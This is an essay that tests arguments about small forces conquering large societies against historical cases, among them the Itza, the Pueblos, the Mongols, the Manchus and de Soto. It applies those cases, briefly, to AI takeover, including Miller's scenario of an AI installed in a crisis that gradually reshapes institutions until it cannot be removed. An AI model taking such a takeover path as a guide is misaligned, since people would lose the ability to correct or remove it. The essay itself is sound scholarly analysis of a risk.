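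The Itza were a Maya people whose capital, Nojpeten, stood on a small island in a lake in northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through peacefully in 1525 on his way to Honduras. In 1623 the Itza killed a Franciscan missionary and his escort. *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom* (Jones, 1998) calls theirs the last unconquered native kingdom in the New World. It fell on 13 March 1697, when little more than a hundred soldiers from Yucatán rowed across the lake and stormed the island.

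The small force that took the island in a morning attacked after more than two years of preparation, according to *The conquest of the last Maya kingdom*, and the Itza ruler and his council had already rejected attempts to negotiate a peaceful surrender. Taking the island didn't end Itza resistance. The book mainly covers 1695 to 1704, as Times Higher Education's *Spanish men behaving badly in the land of the Itzá Maya* notes, and the Spaniards put down an Itza revolt in 1704.

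New Mexico changed hands twice. Coronado turned back in 1542, but Juan de Oñate settled there with several hundred colonists in 1598. The Pueblos, farming peoples who lived in dozens of self-governing towns, paid tribute and put up with Franciscan missions for 82 years. In August 1680 most of the towns rose together under a religious leader named Popé, who had sent them knotted cords to count down the days to the revolt. They killed about 400 colonists and drove some 2,000 more south to El Paso.

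Diego de Vargas led the Spanish back in 1692, and many towns accepted their rule again without a fight. He still had to storm Santa Fe at the end of 1693 and put down a second revolt in 1696. The Spanish governed more lightly after that, and the Hopi, further west, never returned to Spanish control.

### The same wars, read at different dates

The table codes each case by who controlled the territory, starting from the year shown.

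| Case | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapuche, from 1550 | Success: Spaniards have re-established their towns | Failure: the towns are falling | Failure: the Mapuche are independent |
| Chichimeca, from 1550 | Failure: the raids are getting worse | Success: peace and Spanish settlement | Success, but Mexico now rules |
| Itza, from 1525 | Failure: independent | Failure: independent | Success, but Guatemala now rules |
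| Pueblos, from 1598 | Success: colony in place | Success: colony in place | Success, but the United States now rules |

The coding of individual cases is less stable than the overall success rate, which is two in four after both ten and fifty years. The Mapuche and Chichimeca results swap between those dates, and only the Pueblos count as a success both times. After 300 years the rate is three in four, or zero if success requires Spain itself to still be in charge.

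The rate varies even more when all four cases are assessed in the same calendar year. In 1685 Spain controlled only the Chichimeca country among the four, so the rate was 25 percent. By 1700 the Spaniards had retaken New Mexico and captured Nojpeten, which raised the rate to 75 percent. By 1890 all four peoples were living under governments that settlers had founded.

These four cases overstate the problem because they were chosen for having results that changed. Cuba and Guatemala, by contrast, would count as successes both after ten years and after fifty. But the four cases show that a count of conquests needs to judge every outcome after the same number of years, and that the person choosing that number should not know which choice suits the argument.

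The starting date matters as much. The Spaniards needed 172 years to conquer the Itza kingdom if we count from 1525, when Cortés passed through, but two if we count from 1695, when they began seriously preparing to take it. Because Cortés was only passing through, 1695 is the better choice for a list of attempts. A list of contact episodes should start in 1525, since it would include first meetings where nobody tried to conquer anyone. For the Mapuche, starting in 1541, when Valdivia founded Santiago, would move the fifty-year reading to 1591, when the southern towns were still standing, and the case would count as a success instead of a failure.

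A late success may also be the work of a different force from the one that began the conquest. Valdivia led a small expedition, but the army that ended Mapuche independence belonged to a national government with railways and repeating rifles. The Spanish crown won the Chichimeca war with money from the royal treasury. With a longer time limit, outsiders win more often, but their victories are weaker evidence of what a small force can do. Ten years is therefore a fairer limit than three hundred for the conquest argument, even though it counts some eventual conquests as failures.

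### Was Mexico conquered in 1521?

All this matters more to Kokotajlo if his own cases are unclear. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), which metaphorhacker had urged him to read, argues that they are. Restall uses "myth of completion" for the belief that the Spaniards finished conquering the Americas soon after they arrived.

*Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (Far Outliers, 2012) reproduces a book passage that gives several reasons for calling it a myth that the Spanish completed their conquest. Peoples including the Mapuche, the Yaqui of northern Mexico and the Seminoles of Florida held out into the nineteenth century or later. In 1847 the Maya of Yucatán pushed the frontier back to its sixteenth-century position. Revolts were common even where the Spaniards ruled, but most were local and easy to put down, so people thought the colonial era was peaceful.

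Restall points out that even in central Mexico and the Andes, where Spanish power was strongest, the Spaniards generally wanted labour and food from communities that ran themselves, and did not try to govern the population directly. For centuries most people under colonial rule kept their own languages, worked their own fields and answered to their own elders, who learned to use the Spanish courts and often won. Restall argues that for them the conquest was a long negotiation, and that it could not be complete while these communities survived.

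SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* adds that Restall uses one of Cortés's letters to dispute Prescott's account. A year after Tenochtitlán fell, the Spaniards were still plundering, strengthening their fortifications and relying on their allies. The hope of royal rewards led conquerors to play down their allies and also gave them a reason to announce victory early.

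*Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education, criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, because earlier historians had already debunked much of what he calls myth. His academic readers may already have rejected those myths, but Kokotajlo, after looking at the list of seven, said he partly believed some of them, though he fully believed none.

Metaphorhacker applied the same reasoning to the whole period, arguing that nobody in 1800 expected the world of 1890. In 1800, China was still a major power, no single power controlled most of the Americas, and Indian states were winning about as many encounters with Europeans as they lost. The blogger argued that Cortés's expedition looks like the start of European world domination to someone writing in 1890, but would not have looked that way in 1700. Kokotajlo asked in what meaningful sense the Spaniards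 had *not* conquered New Spain within a decade or so, given the forced labour, the destroyed temples and the mines. Metaphorhacker answered that the mines were horrific but involved only a small fraction of the population, and that Cortés and Pizarro never had anything like Nazi Germany's control over occupied Poland.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because Restall's evidence is about how deeply the Spaniards governed, whereas Kokotajlo wants to know whether anyone could still get rid of them. He asked his reader to imagine an American in 1492 who hears of strange invaders across the sea, and to consider whether there would be decades to study them, copy their weapons and unite the quarrelling states against them. He thought events had moved too fast for that. He called the time available the window of opportunity for resistance, and he worried about the equivalent for AI, which might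 last decades after the first human-level system or only a year.

His measure is better for an argument about AI takeover, because people who could no longer remove an AI system from power would have lost control even if it left every mayor in office.

### When did the window close?

The Pueblo revolt of 1680 drove out the Spanish, so the Pueblos still had a chance of winning that year. A Spanish official in 1679 could have cited eighty years of obedience and several failed plots as evidence that they had none. When they lost that chance depends on what counts as expelling the Spanish. If twelve years of freedom are enough, they lost it at some point between 1680 and the failed revolt of 1696. If only a permanent expulsion counts, they may have lost it in 1598, since Spain could always send another expedition from Mexico.

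The destruction of the seven towns shows that the Mapuche could still reverse a conquest at least half a century after Valdivia crossed the Biobío. Some Spaniards suspected this, and in 1576 Melchor Calderón wrote to the king to propose merging several of the southern towns into fewer, stronger ones. By the rising of 1881 the Mapuche could no longer reverse a conquest, and an outsider could have predicted that from the strength of the Chilean army, which had captured Lima that January.

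The Itza are harder to place, because before 1697 they had no invaders to expel. The nearest equivalent is the date after which they could no longer have kept the Spaniards out. Someone who knows the ending might choose the 1540s, when the Spaniards had settled in northern Yucatán as well as Guatemala and could approach the lake from two sides. An observer in 1624, just after the Itza killed the friar and his escort, would probably have thought the Itza could hold out indefinitely. Nothing that happened in the next seventy years shows which view was right.

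The criterion is least helpful with the Chichimeca, who stopped fighting because the Spaniards offered them terms they preferred to war. They could presumably have resumed fighting in 1591. A generation later, after disease had reduced their numbers and farmers from the south had settled among them, they probably couldn't have, but no battle marks when they lost the ability.

Kokotajlo acknowledged this difficulty, saying he might be wrong about Mexico if the Spaniards stayed because too few people wanted them gone rather than because they held power firmly. Restall describes native leaders looking for a middle course between open confrontation and surrender. They may have bargained because resistance was hopeless, or because bargaining gave them most of what they wanted. In the second case, the Spaniards could have remained vulnerable for a long time without anyone trying to expel them.

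Peru offers a better test, because Manco Inca, Pizarro's former puppet, did try. In May 1536 he besieged Cuzco with an army of tens of thousands. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city, along with native allies. A separate Inca attack on Lima failed in August. Pizarro appealed to other Spanish colonies, which sent men and ships. Manco gave up the siege the following spring, when Almagro's men were returning from Chile.

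If Manco had a realistic chance, the conquest was not over in 1533, and the table of Spanish attempts dates Pizarro's success about four years too early. The later date does little harm to Kokotajlo's argument, because the Inca would still have lost their chance to win within five years of Pizarro's arrival. But it does weaken the claim that 168 men conquered an empire, since by 1537 the Spaniards could draw on several colonies for help.

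Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of Cuzco, where he and his sons ruled a small independent state. One of the sons, Titu Cusi, declared himself a vassal of the Spanish king in a treaty of 1566. According to ICT's *Lost Incan City Last Refuge of Warrior Túpac Amaru Found at Last*, the Spaniards sacked Vilcabamba in 1572, promised the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, good treatment if he surrendered, and then beheaded him in Cuzco. The date is important to Restall because it means an Inca state survived for forty years after Pizarro's arrival. It hardly matters by Kokotajlo's criterion, since Vilcabamba could raid the roads but anyone in 1571 could see that it was far too small to retake Peru.

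In 1780, another leader calling himself Túpac Amaru started a revolt that spread across the southern Andes and reached the outskirts of Cuzco. The historian Nathan Wachtel asks how far Vilcabamba and the later Andean revolts belong together. If they were one struggle, anyone coding Peru has to consider whether the window was still open 250 years after Pizarro. Otherwise, the 1780 revolt is a new episode that needs a separate entry in the dataset.

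A revolt can fail even while the window for expelling the conquerors is still open. If each revolt had a one-in-five chance of success, three in a row would still fail about half the time (0.8³ is 51 percent), and a historian looking back at the three defeats might call the cause hopeless. Peoples who seldom rebelled leave even less evidence of when the window closed. Dating its close from the record of revolts will therefore tend to put it too early, which makes conquests look faster than they were.

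Avoiding hindsight means using only what people at the time could have known, such as the size of each side's forces, their weapons and their sources of supply. This gives the right answer for Vilcabamba in 1571 and for the Mapuche in 1881, but it would probably have given the wrong one for the Pueblos in 1679. It gives no clear answer for Mexico in 1522. At most a few thousand Spaniards were living among millions of people, and their safety depended on allies who could have turned on them, as the Sinhalese troops later turned on the Portuguese in Kandy. When much of western Mexico rose in 1541, the allies stayed loyal and tens of thousands of them marched with the viceroy to put the revolt down, but nobody in 1522 could have counted on that.

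## Conquerors absorbed by the people they conquered

In Mexico, the conquered eventually adopted the language and religion of their conquerors. In China, according to a familiar account, the conquerors assimilated instead. The Mongols and later the Manchus each conquered the whole country from the north, and each is said to have then become culturally Chinese, a process historians call Sinicization. This gives critics of the conquest argument a reason not to count either case as a success, since conquerors have not obviously won if their grandchildren are indistinguishable from the conquered.

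The claim that the conquered absorbed their conquerors is mostly wrong about the Mongols in China, and historians still disagree about the Manchus. Even where it is right, it shows only that the conquerors lost their culture, which they could do without losing power.

### The Mongols in China

When Genghis Khan united the Mongols in 1206, they probably numbered fewer than a million. His army had about 129,000 men when he died in 1227. China was then divided between the Jin dynasty in the north, itself founded by Jurchen conquerors from Manchuria, and the Song dynasty in the south. The two states had more than 100 million subjects in total, so the people the Mongols set out to rule probably outnumbered them by more than 100 to 1.

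Genghis attacked the Jin in 1211, and his son Ögedei destroyed them in 1234. The war against the Song began the next year and lasted until 1279. Cavalry was of limited use against walled cities, wide rivers and a navy, so the Mongols relied on other people's skills. Engineers from the Middle East built the stone-throwing machines that ended a five-year siege of the fortress city of Xiangyang in 1273. Its commander, Lü Wenhuan, then changed sides and helped the Mongols advance down the Yangzi. By then Chinese soldiers and sailors made up much of the large army with which Genghis's grandson Kublai Khan finished the conquest. The army that took Tenochtitlán was also large and included many men from outside the conquering people.

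Kublai gave his dynasty a Chinese name, Yuan, in 1271 and governed through Chinese-style ministries, but the Mongols did not merge with their subjects. They ranked themselves first, western and central Asians second, northern Chinese third and southern Chinese last. They held no civil service examinations, the usual route into government for educated Chinese men, until 1315, and then reserved half the places for the top two groups.

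*Beyond National History* (Rawski 2012) describes how Herbert Franke and Denis Twitchett, two editors of the *Cambridge History of China*, challenged the old account of Sinicization in 1994. They studied four peoples who ruled part or all of China between 907 and 1368, including the Mongols. Each applied different laws to different groups of subjects, employed Chinese and non-Chinese officials, devised its own script and stayed apart from the population. Franke and Twitchett concluded that these regimes succeeded by governing Chinese and Inner Asian subjects at the same time, and that Sinicization was not the key.

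The way Yuan rule ended supports them, because the court could still retreat to the steppe, which it could not have done if it had dissolved into Chinese society. Rebellions spread from 1351, and in 1368 an army sent by Zhu Yuanzhang, who had just founded the Ming dynasty, approached the capital at present-day Beijing. The emperor, Toghon Temür, fled north with his court. His successors kept claiming the Yuan title on the steppe, and Mongol khans descended from Genghis remained a threat to the Ming for generations.

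Many Mongols did stay behind. According to Mongol chronicles written centuries later, only 60,000 out of 400,000 escaped, though these figures are closer to legend than to a count. The new Ming emperor banned Mongol dress and encouraged intermarriage, and most of those who stayed gradually became Chinese. The better reason to count the conquest as a failure is that the Chinese drove the Mongols out, 89 years after the last Song resistance ended. Assimilation can't be the reason, because it happened after the Mongols had lost power.

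### Persia and the western steppe

Assimilation is much clearer among the Mongols who went west. Kublai's brother Hülegü sacked Baghdad in 1258 and founded a dynasty in Persia, the Ilkhans, who relied on Persian officials to run their finances. His great-grandson Ghazan converted to Islam in 1295 while fighting for the throne, and had Buddhist temples destroyed after he won it. The Mongols of the Golden Horde, on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, also adopted Islam, and they took up the Turkic language of the Kipchaks, nomads they had conquered. The fourteenth-century Arab scholar al-Umari reported that the two peoples had intermarried until the Mongols looked like Kipchaks.

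None of this removed them from power. Ghazan's conversion probably strengthened his position, since most of his subjects and many of his soldiers were Muslims. His dynasty broke up after 1335 because its last effective ruler died without an heir and the great families fought over the succession. Russian princes paid tribute to the Golden Horde for well over a century after its rulers became Muslims, so Russian peasants had little reason to care about the khans' change of religion or language. A branch of Genghis's family governed Crimea until 1783.

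The Golden Horde also shows that "the conquered" may be several peoples. Its Mongols merged with other nomads, and never became Russian.

### How the Manchus took China

The Manchus were descended mainly from the Jurchens, whose earlier dynasty the Mongols had destroyed. Around 1600 a chieftain named Nurhaci began grouping the Jurchens into companies of 300 men, and then into larger units called banners. Each banner included the soldiers' families and slaves, and membership passed from parents to children. Nurhaci's son Hong Taiji named the people Manchu in 1635 and the dynasty Qing in 1636, and he added Mongol and Chinese banners.

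*Tributary Labour Relations in China During the Ming-Qing Transition* (Moll-Murata 2016) cites an estimate of 300,000 to 500,000 adult men in the banners in 1644. About 43 percent were Manchu, 22 percent Mongol and 35 percent Chinese. That makes 130,000 to 215,000 Manchu men in a war to conquer a country of perhaps 150 million people, or roughly one for every thousand inhabitants. Other counts, made a few years later when many more Chinese had joined, put the Manchu share of the banners at about one in six.

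Mark Elliott (1990), in *Bannerman and Townsman*, thinks it misleading to call the whole invading army Manchu. The Manchus were a tiny group relative to the population, but unlike 500 adventurers on an unfamiliar coast, they had a state with a Chinese-style government and had ruled Chinese farmers in southern Manchuria for more than twenty years.

The Manchus had also learned there that close contact with the Chinese could go badly. Moll-Murata describes how Nurhaci ordered Jurchens in some areas to move in with Chinese households on equal terms. The Chinese hated this and rebelled, and Jurchens accused their hosts of poisoning them. Nurhaci then handed many Chinese over to his officials in near-slavery. Hong Taiji separated the two peoples and put the Chinese under their own officials. According to Elliott, the Manchus concluded that the two groups got along best at a distance, and they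 later applied this lesson in cities across China.

In April 1644 the Chinese rebel Li Zicheng captured Beijing, and the Ming emperor hanged himself. Wu Sangui, the Ming general guarding the pass between Manchuria and the capital, asked the Manchu regent Dorgon for help. Together they defeated Li in May. Dorgon entered Beijing in June and placed his six-year-old nephew on the throne.

The conquest of the south was far bloodier. In May 1645 Qing troops massacred the inhabitants of Yangzhou after the city refused to surrender. In July Dorgon ordered Chinese men to adopt the queue, the Manchu hairstyle, by shaving the front of the head and braiding the rest. They had ten days to comply, on pain of death. Many Chinese considered their hair a gift from their parents that they had no right to cut, and some towns that had already submitted rebelled. Qing forces, many of them Chinese, killed tens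 of thousands of people in Jiading and Jiangyin.

A common estimate is that 25 million people, about one in six, died during the change from Ming to Qing rule. The figure is a rough inference from poor population records. It includes deaths from the Chinese rebellions, famine and disease, and nobody can say how many people the Qing armies killed. Death tolls for individual places are no more reliable. An eyewitness account gives 800,000 dead at Yangzhou, which is probably more people than lived there.

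Resistance on the mainland largely ended in the early 1660s, and the Qing took Taiwan from Zheng Chenggong's grandson in 1683. *A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners* (2016) puts the rule of the Manchus and their banner allies at 267 years. They lost power after army units mutinied in October 1911 and one province after another broke away. The court negotiated an abdication in February 1912 that let the child emperor keep his title and live in the palace on a state allowance. In 1932, according to Rigger's *Voices of Manchu Identity, 1635—1935*, the former emperor was back in Manchuria as a powerless figure under Japanese protection. Most other Manchus stayed where they were.

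### The dispute over Sinicization

*Re-Orienting the Manchus*, Edward Rhoads's review of a book by Pei Huang, describes how the modern argument began. In 1967 Ho Ping-ti of the University of Chicago called the Qing the most successful dynasty of conquest in Chinese history. He attributed this mainly to "a policy of systematic sinicization" by its early rulers, who he thought became such thorough Confucians that their state was a better model of Confucian government than earlier Chinese dynasties.

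Rawski attacked this view in 1996, in her address as president of the Association for Asian Studies. She argued that the Qing built such a large empire because they could draw on cultural ties with the Mongols and other Inner Asian peoples and governed those peoples separately from the Chinese provinces. In her view, Ho had read modern Chinese nationalism back into the past.

Ho's reply, *In defense of Sinicization* (1998), restated the original claim and pointed to the Taiping rebellion of 1851 to 1864, which nearly brought down the dynasty. The rebels were Chinese and wanted to overthrow the Manchus, but Confucian gentlemen raised armies and saved their foreign rulers. On Ho's account, they did so because the court had made itself the defender of their own beliefs.

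This is strong evidence that the Chinese elite accepted the dynasty. It is weaker evidence that the Manchus had become Chinese, since people can fight for foreign rulers who protect their property, particularly when the alternative is a movement that burns Confucian books. The Tlaxcalans, for example, fought for Cortés knowing he was a foreigner.

Huang's 2011 book makes the fullest case for cultural change. It begins long before 1644, with Chinese captives teaching the Jurchens to farm and traders meeting at frontier markets. The Manchus later copied the Ming ministries and legal code, took Chinese-style personal names, gave up cremation, forgot their language and wrote poems in Chinese. Rhoads accepts that they became Sinicized "to a great extent", but lists many differences that Huang leaves out. Manchu women did not bind their feet. Most banner people went by a personal name without a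 family name, and their officials mourned a dead parent for 100 days instead of the 27 months customary among the Chinese. These differences lasted to the end of the dynasty.

The legal differences were larger. Rhoads's own book, *Manchus and Han* (2000), finds that the banner people of the late nineteenth century still had their own officials and were under separate jurisdiction. About half lived around Beijing, and most of the others belonged to 91 provincial garrisons. In Beijing, they occupied the Inner City, from which the conquerors had expelled everyone else in the 1640s. Bannermen could be soldiers, officials or farmers, but the law barred them from trade. In most provinces, they needed permission to travel more than about seven miles from their garrison.

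In 1957 the historian Mary Wright argued that Manchus and Chinese were practically indistinguishable by the mid-nineteenth century, and that an edict of 1865 had removed most of the remaining barriers. Rhoads read the edict and found that it merely allowed banner people to leave the banner system if they asked. He found no evidence that many did, and concluded that the government never carried the edict out.

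Elliott's account of the British attack on Zhenjiang, a city on the Yangzi, in 1842 provides a test of Wright's claim. The garrison and the townspeople do not seem to have regarded each other as indistinguishable. The garrison had moved inside the city walls after 1659, when its soldiers threw the inhabitants out of the southwest quarter, seized their houses and built a wall around them. As the British fleet approached in 1842, the Manchu commander shut the city gates, hunted for traitors among the Chinese and made mass arrests. Relations between the garrison and the townspeople collapsed before the British arrived. When the city fell, many bannermen killed their wives and children and then themselves.

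Panic in one city is not conclusive evidence about a whole empire, and soldiers often get on badly with civilians. But banner soldiers legally belonged to a hereditary group separate from the townspeople, so the divide between soldiers and civilians was also partly ethnic.

The scholars who reject Sinicization disagree about when the Manchus became an ethnic group. As Rawski explains, Pamela Crossley traced three generations of one banner family and concluded that a shared ethnic feeling developed only late in the dynasty, in response to Chinese hostility. The Taiping rebels had massacred bannermen, and Chinese nationalists later called for the Manchus' expulsion. Elliott thinks the feeling was older and influenced Qing policy throughout. In *The Manchu Way* (2001), he argues that the dynasty's power rested on both Confucian legitimacy and what he calls "ethnic sovereignty", which depended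 on the conquerors holding together as a group. By the early 1700s the court was alarmed that the Manchus were losing their old ways and urged them to keep up their language and archery. The appeals largely failed, but the banners kept the group distinct even after many members could no longer speak Manchu.

Historians in China have mostly resisted this view. *A New Look at the Fundamental Characteristics of the Qing Dynasty History*, a 2018 book by Zhong Han, rebuts the American historians Crossley, Elliott, Rawski, Rhoads and Peter Perdue. In *Why the Manchus Matter*, a 2013 interview in The China Story, Elliott said that some senior Chinese scholars whose work he respects think he exaggerates the importance of the Manchus and neglects the vast Chinese majority. He added that the subject is politically sensitive because the People's Republic inherited much of its territory from the Qing.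 Favorable accounts of the Manchu conquest can also cause anger. In 2008 a man waiting in line at a book signing slapped the popular historian Yan Chongnian for making the conquest sound better than it was.

The surviving sources may also favour the older account. Chinese regimes wrote most of the records of their dealings with non-Chinese peoples, which Rawski, borrowing Perdue's phrase, calls a "hegemony of inscription". A historian who reads only Chinese will naturally see the Manchus at their most Chinese. Huang used no Manchu-language sources, and remarked that the Manchu archives might contain nothing about Sinicization. But evidence that the Manchus had *not* assimilated would be just as relevant, and those archives are an obvious place to look for it.

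Ho and Huang are right that most Manchus lost their language and much of their way of life. Their critics are also right that the Manchus remained a separate ruling caste, which matters more for the conquest argument because a caste can keep its privileges after losing its language.

### Miller's emergency ally

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, James Miller uses the Manchus as an example of a successful takeover and does not mention Sinicization. He stresses Wu Sangui's invitation to them. In his analogy, people bring in a powerful AI system to deal with a crisis and put it at the centre of military and economic decisions. The system then gradually changes personnel and incentives until nobody can restore the old order, even if they regret the bargain.

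The Manchus, however, had been at war with the Ming since 1618, and Dorgon was already marching on China when Wu's letter reached him. Wu had to choose between two enemies, and his choice gave the Manchus the pass and a useful army. But they might well have entered China without him, as their raiding parties had done several times since 1629. They were therefore a rather different kind of ally from an AI system that a government builds and installs itself.

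The conquerors kept the Ming ministries, most of the Ming legal code and the examinations, and placed the banners and a Manchu court above them. Miller's further claim that they rebuilt the state in their own image is therefore at best half right.

His claim about regret is much better supported than he shows. Wu, who had opened the pass, became a prince with his own territory in the southwest. When the court moved to take it away in 1673, he rebelled, called for the restoration of Chinese customs, and tried to reverse the conquest he had helped bring about. He and his allies overran much of southern China, but he died in 1678, and the Qing had crushed the revolt by 1681.

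### Power, interests and culture

Miller and the critics who stress assimilation can both describe the Manchu case accurately because they are answering different questions. Possible questions include who held power, whose interests the new rulers served, and whose culture survived.

The Qing conquest clearly succeeded in giving the Manchus power. Rhoads reports that banner people were slightly more than 1 percent of the population in the late Qing, and that the state reserved half of all high government posts for them. At those proportions, a banner member was about a hundred times as likely as anyone else to hold such a post. The Manchus lost some power after the Taiping war, when Chinese governors kept their own armies and revenues, but that was two centuries after the conquest. Kokotajlo's proposed measure is whether the conquered still have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders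 out. The Chinese had lost that chance by 1681 at the latest and did not regain it for generations.

It is harder to say whose interests the Qing served. The conquerors rewarded themselves with land, silver and grain, and a Chinese nationalist complained in 1903 that the Manchus neither farmed nor worked and lived off everyone else. But most Manchus did not live well. The number of salaried soldiers stayed roughly fixed while the banner population grew, and Rhoads estimates that by the late Qing only about one banner man in ten had a salaried post. The others could not legally open a shop. The banner system was designed to keep the dynasty in power, and some of the resulting hardship fell on the descendants of the men who had fought for it.

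Many Chinese did well under Manchu rule. Landowning families kept their estates and their access to government office. Land taxes were light by the standards of the time, and the population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century. Moll-Murata says the long internal peace after 1683 made that growth possible. The people who died in 1645 saw none of these benefits, and the Dzungars, a Mongol people in Central Asia, fared worst of all. In the 1750s, Qing armies destroyed them as a nation through killing, expulsion and enslavement, while smallpox killed many more.

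Conquerors may look after the people they conquer without sharing their values. According to one story, some Mongol nobles proposed around 1230 to clear the farmers out of northern China and turn the land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser of Khitan descent, persuaded Ögedei to spare the farmers because taxing them would bring in 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. Such protection lasts only as long as the rulers need what their subjects produce. Critics who find assimilation reassuring should ask how much of the mild treatment came from this need instead.

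Chinese culture clearly prevailed, but it also changed. Very few native speakers of Manchu are left in Manchuria, though a closely related language, Xibe, survives among the descendants of a garrison in China's far northwest. Chinese men wore the queue, a Manchu hairstyle, for more than 250 years. They also took up the bannermen's riding jacket, and after the dynasty fell, Chinese women adopted a version of the Manchu gown. More than ten million people in China are officially Manchu today, but Elliott warns against treating them as the same group as the conquerors. The government revived the category in the 1950s, and many people registered as Manchu after 1980, when minority status brought advantages.

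| Conquest | Who held power | Whose interests | Whose culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongols in China | Mongols, until the Ming drove them out in 1368 | Mainly the Mongols and their Asian allies | Chinese culture survived, and so did Mongol culture on the steppe |
| Mongols in Persia | Mongols, until the succession failed in 1335 | Mainly the Mongols, though Ghazan's reforms eased the burden on farmers | Persian and Islamic |
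| Manchus in China | Manchus, until 1912 | Disputed | Mostly Chinese, with Manchu dress and hair |

The best case for counting the Manchus as absorbed is that the state governed much as it had before, even though Manchus held the throne. A Chinese magistrate in 1750 had passed much the same examinations as his predecessor in 1600, and he collected similar taxes and applied much the same law in the name of a Confucian emperor. If a takeover leaves people living largely as they did before, under rulers who have come to share their beliefs, it seems odd to call that a defeat for them, at least for those born a century later.

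The Qing takeover arguably still counts as a conquest because the Chinese had no say in how they were ruled. The emperors adopted the parts of Chinese culture that helped them rule, but they gave their subjects no choice on matters they cared about, such as hairstyles and garrisons. If they had wanted the land for pasture instead of taxes, the civil service examinations would not have protected anyone.

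The second reading is the relevant one for the conquest argument, which concerns whether a small group can take control. Absorption bears on how bad a takeover would be. It took generations and happened through nurses, tutors, marriages and neighbours. We can't learn from the Manchus whether anything would change an AI system's aims in a similar way, or how quickly, because that depends on facts about AI.

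### The Normans in England

The same distinction holds outside China. Miller's catalogue includes the Normans, whose few thousand knights and allies defeated the English army at Hastings in 1066. He notes that they then reorganised landholding, law and church offices and shut out the native elite. By 1086 English lords held only around a twentieth of the land. The settlers probably numbered no more than a few tens of thousands in a country of about two million people.

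Their descendants nevertheless ended up speaking English, though it had taken in many French words. Henry IV, who took the throne in 1399, was probably the first king since the conquest whose mother tongue was English. But the English did not get their land back. The Normans were themselves partly descended from Vikings who had settled in France in the tenth century and had given up Norse for French while keeping Normandy.

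### Absorbed conquerors as a sample of winners

A group can be absorbed as a ruling class only after it has taken power, so a list of conquerors absorbed by China leaves out everyone who attacked China and failed. The saying that China absorbs its conquerors is sometimes cited against the famous victories, but it too is based only on successful conquests, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

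Esen, the leader of the Oirats, a western Mongol people, is one of those left out. In 1449 he destroyed a much larger Ming army at Tumu, northwest of Beijing, and captured the emperor. Cortés and Pizarro later each used a captive ruler to govern an empire, but the Ming court defended the capital and put the emperor's half-brother on the throne, which left Esen with a captive who was no longer emperor. Esen sent him home the next year. The Yuan had failures too, including two invasions of Japan and an expedition to Java, all under Kublai, who also conquered the Song.

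Counting the Mongols and Manchus as successes removes one of the critics' counterexamples but adds little support for the other side. Both armies were far too large to be closely comparable to a few hundred Spaniards, and both belonged to states with long experience of war against their target. An estimate of how often steppe peoples managed to take China would have to include Esen, and leave out or list separately the many leaders who raided the frontier for years without trying to govern the land behind it. Kublai's failures overseas would belong in a wider count of Mongol invasions.

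## What separated the successful conquests from the failures

Kokotajlo credits the three conquests mainly to technology and to strategic cunning, which he thinks the Europeans had learned from experience elsewhere. The failed Spanish expeditions can be used to test this explanation, and the most informative of them resembled a successful expedition in almost every other way.

### De Soto in Peru and in North America

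Hernando de Soto took part in Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire before he led a failed expedition of his own. In November 1532 he rode into the camp of the Inca ruler Atahualpa as Pizarro's envoy, and the next day he helped capture him. Pizarro had 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. When de Soto landed in Florida less than seven years later, he had more than three times as many men and horses, and he had seen firsthand how Pizarro won.

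The two targets differed much more than the two expeditions did. The Spaniards could send orders through Atahualpa across an empire more than two thousand miles long. Atahualpa had also just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar. Huáscar's supporters had their own reasons to help the Spaniards fight Atahualpa's generals. In North America, each chief's authority ended a few days' march away. Some chiefs sent warriors with de Soto. In 1541 the ruler of Casqui, in present-day Arkansas, joined him in attacking a rival town, but the Casqui warriors soon went home with their plunder.

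De Soto's experience may even have hurt him. At Cofitachequi, in present-day South Carolina, many of his men wanted to stop and settle. A Portuguese member of the expedition wrote that de Soto refused because he was looking for another treasure like Atahualpa's. A less ambitious leader with the same army might have left a colony behind, so the expedition failed partly because of what de Soto wanted.

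### Cortés in Mexico and Montejo in Yucatán

Francisco de Montejo sailed with Cortés in 1519 but missed the march on Tenochtitlán because Cortés sent him to Spain that summer to plead Cortés's case at court. Montejo later invaded Yucatán with about 400 men, compared with Cortés's 500, and similar weapons. His lieutenant there, Alonso Dávila, had been one of Cortés's captains. The Maya, like the peoples of central Mexico, had towns and organised armies but no steel or horses.

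No single ruler controlled Yucatán, which had some sixteen provinces, each with its own ruler or council. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the Montejos tried desperately to make sense of the region's politics and ended up with a series of often unreliable alliances with families that each controlled a small area. The Maya had also had more warning than the Aztecs. They had fought off a Spanish expedition in 1517, and according to Spanish chroniclers, a shipwrecked sailor named Gonzalo Guerrero had married into a Maya family and taught the Maya how to fight the Spanish.

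The younger Montejo's success in the 1540s is an even closer comparison with his father's failures, because both were trying to conquer the same territory. The ruler of Maní fought on the son's side, but this may not have been decisive, since Maní and several other western provinces had also been friendly to the Spaniards in the early 1530s. By 1540, however, Peru was no longer drawing away so many soldiers, the Spaniards knew the country better, and the Maya had been through famine and a murderous feud between Maní and one of its neighbours.

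### Which advantages the losers also had

The table sets the two successes beside the two failures.

| Possible cause | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–35 | De Soto in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, horses and guns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience of earlier conquests | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large allied armies | Yes | Yes, after Atahualpa's capture | No, only a few friendly provinces | No, only brief local help |
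| One ruler to seize | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Epidemic among the defenders | Yes, from 1520 | Yes, before he arrived | Probably, some years earlier | Possibly, in places |
| Supply by sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ships came, but he turned inland |

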